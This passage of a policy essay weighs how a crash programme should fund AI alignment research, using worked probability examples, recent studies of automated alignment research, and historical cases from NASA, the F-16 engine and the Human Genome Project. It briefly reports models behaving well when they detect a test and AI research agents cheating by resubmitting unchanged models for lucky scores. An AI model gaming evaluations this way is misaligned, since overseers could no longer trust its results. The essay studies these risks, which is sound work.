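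Suppose a programme can fund only one of two approaches. Approach A would be ready in two years and has a 40 per cent chance of working. Approach B would take five years and has a 70 per cent chance. If dangerously capable AI has the same chance h of arriving in any year, the probability that the chosen approach works and is ready in time is 0.4 × (1 − h)² for A and 0.7 × (1 − h)⁵ for B.

| Chance of arrival each year | A works in time | B works in time |
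|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 54% |
| 10% | 32% | 41% |
| 17% | 28% | 28% |
| 25% | 23% | 17% |

If the chance of AI arriving is 17 per cent a year, it has an even chance of arriving within a little under four years. Someone who expects it sooner than that should choose A, even if they agree that B is the better approach. A short timeline also reduces the harm from lock-in. In Arthur's example of a technology that improves slowly, choosing it left adopters worse off as a group only after 61 of them had adopted it, and a field with a close deadline may never reach that point.

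How good the approach has to be depends on how long it needs to work. If the aim is only to get the first superintelligent systems to help align later ones, the method has to work for just a generation or two of AI.

This argument's weak point is that nobody knows the deadline, and a government can bring it closer. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that an American race to build AGI could weaken safety practices and provoke China, which they think is not yet determined to race to superintelligence. This warning applies mainly to programmes that build AI, but alignment research can speed up AI too. For example, training on human feedback helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

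### A wrong answer with official approval

Researchers who fail to find a working alignment method may know that they have failed, or they may convince themselves that a bad method works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, treats the second failure as a separate danger, because developers would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe. The paper is about research done by AI, but a government programme under pressure to announce success could make the same mistake.

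Suppose officials approve a method that has a 60 per cent chance of working, and developers release their systems because of the approval. The chance of a disaster is 40 per cent for each release. If officials had admitted that no method was good enough, perhaps half the releases would not have gone ahead, and the rest would have used weaker methods that fail 70 per cent of the time. The chance of a disaster would then be 35 per cent for each planned release, so the admission would be slightly safer. But if developers held back only a quarter of the releases, the chance would be 53 per cent, and approving the imperfect method would be clearly better.

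So the case against a premature answer depends largely on whether admitting the gap would slow anyone down. Some signs suggest it might. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also said they could support managing the pace. But the head of the Super Intelligence Force has rejected a coordinated slowdown, and even a company that would welcome a general pause may not pause alone.

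### What a budget of 100 can buy

A director who is unsure which approach is right can develop one, develop several, or pay for tests first. Suppose the budget is 100 and each approach independently has a 30 per cent chance of being right. The best plan then depends on the cost of fully developing an approach and on how accurate the tests are.

| Plan | Chance of success if full development costs 40 | If it costs 60 |
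|---|---|---|
| Develop one approach, untested | 30% | 30% |
| Split the budget between two, untested | 51% | 0% |
| Test three for 10 each, then develop one that passes (perfect test) | 66% | 66% |
| The same, with a test that is right 80% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| The same, with a test that reveals nothing | 30% | 30% |

If developing each approach costs 40, the budget covers two, which nearly doubles the chance of success. If each costs 60, splitting the budget between two leaves both unfinished.

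Testing three approaches costs 30 and leaves 70, enough to develop one whether development costs 40 or 60. If the tests are perfect, the plan fails only when all three approaches are wrong, which happens 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). If the tests are right 80 per cent of the time, the plan is about as good as developing two untested approaches when development costs 40. It is far better than any other option when development costs 60, so tests are most valuable when full development is expensive.

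A test can also make the choice of approach worse. Suppose the wrong approaches teach a model to behave well whenever it detects a test, so that 80 per cent of them pass, while only half of the right ones do. The chance of success then falls to 22 per cent, lower than if the director had picked an approach at random. This could happen in alignment, because models already behave differently when they detect a test.

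Suppose the tests delay the programme by a year. If development costs 60, a perfect test is still worth running unless the chance of AI arriving in any given year is above 54 per cent. For the test that is right 80 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 40 per cent. If development costs 40, the director could fund two untested approaches straight away, so waiting is harder to justify. The threshold for a perfect test falls to about 22 per cent, and the less reliable test isn't worth any delay. A director who can afford to develop only one approach needs to be very confident that AI will arrive soon before skipping a year of good tests.

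### When AI does the research

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which reduces the resources each attempt needs but may also shorten the time available. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

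Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. IFP notes that independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. The results may differ partly because the public cannot see the newest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much clearer in the data on Anthropic's unreleased models.

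Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what a doubling would imply for researchers' productivity. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so methods would have to be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, she calculates, researchers' labour would have to be about four to nine times as productive. She guesses about ten times, because keeping up the pace gets harder as the easy ideas run out. The model is rough, though Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12.

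The case for a crash programme depends on whether alignment research speeds up as much as capabilities research. Suppose dangerous systems are six years away at the old pace and an alignment approach needs four more years. If capabilities research doubles its speed, the systems arrive in three years, and alignment research has to go at least a third faster to be ready. Even if alignment research also doubles its speed, the spare time for correcting a mistake shrinks from two years to one, while annual budgets and congressional hearings would not speed up at all.

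Some alignment research has already become much faster. Anthropic researchers had AI agents work on how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people closed 23 per cent of the performance gap in seven days, and that the agents then closed 97 per cent in five more days, at $22 per agent-hour. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call human researchers the bottleneck in alignment and think this kind of automation is already practical.

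Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five AI agents a wider range of problems to fix. The ten known failures included deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever a user believes. An agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best AI method beat the best human one on the seven failures for which experienced human researchers also proposed methods. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the winning AI method had the best of about 150 noisy scores. But an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a person.

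The agents also concentrated on a few approaches. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic technique, and on power seeking 95 per cent did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which the agents had all read. The agents weren't locked in, since they changed technique on two of the failures when another scored better. When the researchers accepted only methods that another model judged novel, the agents found more original methods that scored at least as well. In a broader audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. A programme can apparently get more variety from AI researchers if it asks for it.

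The cheaper it is to try approaches, the more the accuracy of the tests matters. If AI cut the cost of a test from 10 to 2 in the budget example, the director could test 20 approaches and still afford to develop one at 60. With perfect tests, success would be almost certain. With tests that are right 80 per cent of the time, the chance of success would rise only from 50 to 63 per cent, because 37 per cent of the approaches that pass would be wrong however many the director tried. With uninformative tests, it would stay at 30 per cent.

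Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors shared by many of the AI systems doing research. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may all overlook the same flaw, and training them on human approval favours mistakes that people don't notice. Suppose a new system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and ten papers would each halve the odds of danger on their own. If the papers are independent, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to 0.1 per cent. If all ten rest on one assumption and provide only as much evidence as a single paper, it falls only to 33 per cent. Using models from several developers would help somewhat, though those models also learn from much of the same text.

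Automation may also help capabilities research more than alignment. Chen and colleagues could run hundreds of half-hour trials because public benchmarks already measured the ten failures they studied. They expect harder failures to appear only when AI agents work for days at a time, so each trial would take longer. They also caught their own agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score.

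### One project or several?

A crash programme that needed access to the newest models might end up inside a single national project to build AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether such a project would be a good idea. Merging the Western projects would probably reduce racing between companies. It could also improve security and pool enough computing power to lengthen America's lead, leaving more time to slow down later.

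However, China might respond by centralising too. A single project would be a more attractive target for theft and would probably be more bureaucratic. It would also remove the rival companies that have the expertise, and a commercial reason, to expose each other's failings. Forethought's researchers found it very unclear whether centralising would help, but guessed it would be harmful on balance because it would concentrate so much power. They thought how well a project was run mattered more than the number of projects.

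If each project has a 40 per cent chance of solving alignment, a single project leaves a 60 per cent chance that nobody solves it. With five independent projects, that chance falls to 8 per cent, but the chance that all five solve it is 1 per cent. Having several projects is therefore much better than having one if those that fail can copy a successful method before any of them releases something dangerous, and much worse if they can't. A government could get some of the benefits of both arrangements by centralising control over the release of the most powerful models while paying for alignment research in many places.

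Secrecy would undermine that arrangement. METR could at least say which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. A classified programme might not allow even that, and an outsider like Philip Abelson, who kept developing thermal diffusion for the navy, would not know which approaches the programme had dropped. The good reasons for keeping a model's parameters and some of its dangerous abilities secret apply much less to the results of alignment tests, including negative ones.

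In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make a single American project safer, without recommending that one be created. She would give each safety approach its own team, since nobody yet knows which will work. The teams would meet regularly and could merge if one direction looked especially promising. A board of technical experts would have legal power to stop the training of new models, and the project's leaders would keep the option of abandoning the race. Merging the teams is the step that risks lock-in, so a rule about what evidence justifies a merger would probably do more to prevent it than starting with a large number of teams.

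### Staged money and a protected rival

A programme can make a choice easier to reverse by paying for one stage at a time. NASA did this in 2006, when it wanted private companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station. It chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler and paid them as they met agreed milestones. Kistler failed to raise the private money it had promised, so NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying about $32 million of a possible $207 million. It used most of the rest to bring in Orbital Sciences. SpaceX first delivered cargo to the station in 2012 and Orbital in 2013.

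NASA could easily tell whether a company had raised its money or flown its rocket, but an alignment team can meet a milestone by publishing a paper that makes nobody safer. Milestones would work better if the programme paid teams for finding out whether their approach works, including when they show convincingly that it fails.

Reserving part of the budget for a rival approach protects that approach from managers who want to concentrate on the favourite. In the late 1970s the US Air Force relied on Pratt & Whitney alone for the engines of its F-16 fighter, and those engines had reliability problems. The Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative. In 1984 it gave General Electric about three-quarters of the next year's order and Pratt & Whitney the rest. Both companies kept selling engines for the fighter, and Pratt & Whitney's became more reliable.

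Congress later tried to repeat this with the F-35, but the Pentagon considered a second engine wasteful and cancelled it in 2011, after the country had spent about $3 billion on it. A reserve therefore needs protection from the managers, and it has to be big enough to produce something useful. In the budget example where development costs 60, a reserve of 20 could pay for two tests but not for finishing a rival approach.

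### Critics and other funders

Independent critics can tell a programme's leaders and the public what insiders would rather not say, as METR has done for Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that a company report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models. The company had already written that it might do so imminently, so METR's influence is hard to judge.

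METR took no payment for its assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. But Anthropic chose to give METR access and decided what METR could publish. A state programme could instead give its critics a legal right of access and a separate budget that the director can't cut.

Staff also need a way to raise concerns. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a dissent channel in which a representative speaks for an anonymous objector. For emergencies she points to CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. That would help with a sudden danger, but the evidence that an approach is failing usually builds up slowly, and a fast channel does little to make anyone act on it.

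Britain is an example of how separate funders can keep different approaches going. ARIA's Safeguarded AI backs one formal approach, while the Alignment Project backs many. Neither needs the other's permission, so a mistake by one set of managers would not end the other's work. It is too early to judge the scientific results, since the Alignment Project announced its first grants only in February 2026. Safeguarded AI has £59 million, about twice as much as the Alignment Project, so having two funders has not balanced Britain's spending.

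Philanthropists can add to the variety of approaches. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* (2025) describes focused research organisations, non-profit teams of about 20 to 30 scientists and engineers who work on one defined problem for a limited time. Convergent Research has launched ten of them with money from more than 30 philanthropists, and the British government has funded another. This account comes from the chair of Convergent Research, who can be expected to favour them. Such a team would suit an approach that is too big for a university grant but too uncertain for a national programme.

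### Open results and an end date

Publishing results lets people outside a programme continue what it has dropped. In 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed to release DNA sequences, generally within 24 hours. Celera, a private company racing them, restricted the use of its own sequences until the public project had sequenced the same genes. The economist Heidi Williams estimated that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by about 20 to 30 per cent.

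The results of sharing in AI-run research look similar so far. When Chen and colleagues stopped their five agents from reading each other's findings on sycophancy, the agents closed 17 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, down from 23 per cent. That was a single run, and sharing can also lead everyone to abandon a good approach after the same unlucky result. The agents had to write down each method and the reasons for it before they saw its score, so they could not invent a justification afterwards. As a precaution, a funder could ask human teams to do the same, and to finish their planned trials even if another team reports a failure.

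An end date makes a programme stop by default, so nobody has to find the courage to end it. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended on schedule, which helped its researchers move on. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the rules for running the first AGI project should be explicitly temporary, and its *An international project to develop AGI* takes Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as its model.

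Intelsat began in 1964 under interim rules that gave Comsat, an American company, most of the votes and the job of running the system. The members had agreed to negotiate permanent rules later. The talks were slow, but new rules took effect in 1973, and the United States lost its majority. If the interim rules had had no expiry date, the Americans would have had much less reason to negotiate.

End dates can also deter researchers. The Alignment Project has no promised successor, so its grants give a young researcher little reason to spend years learning a neglected approach. The Tony Blair Institute instead proposes a network of "invention labs" with secure funding for at least 15 years and a total budget of £250 million a year. The labs would choose their own directions, so long funding would be less likely to commit them to one approach. A crash programme could give researchers long contracts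 but fund each approach for a short term. If an approach failed its two-year review, its researchers would keep their jobs and get paid time to learn another, so they would have less reason to defend the failed one.
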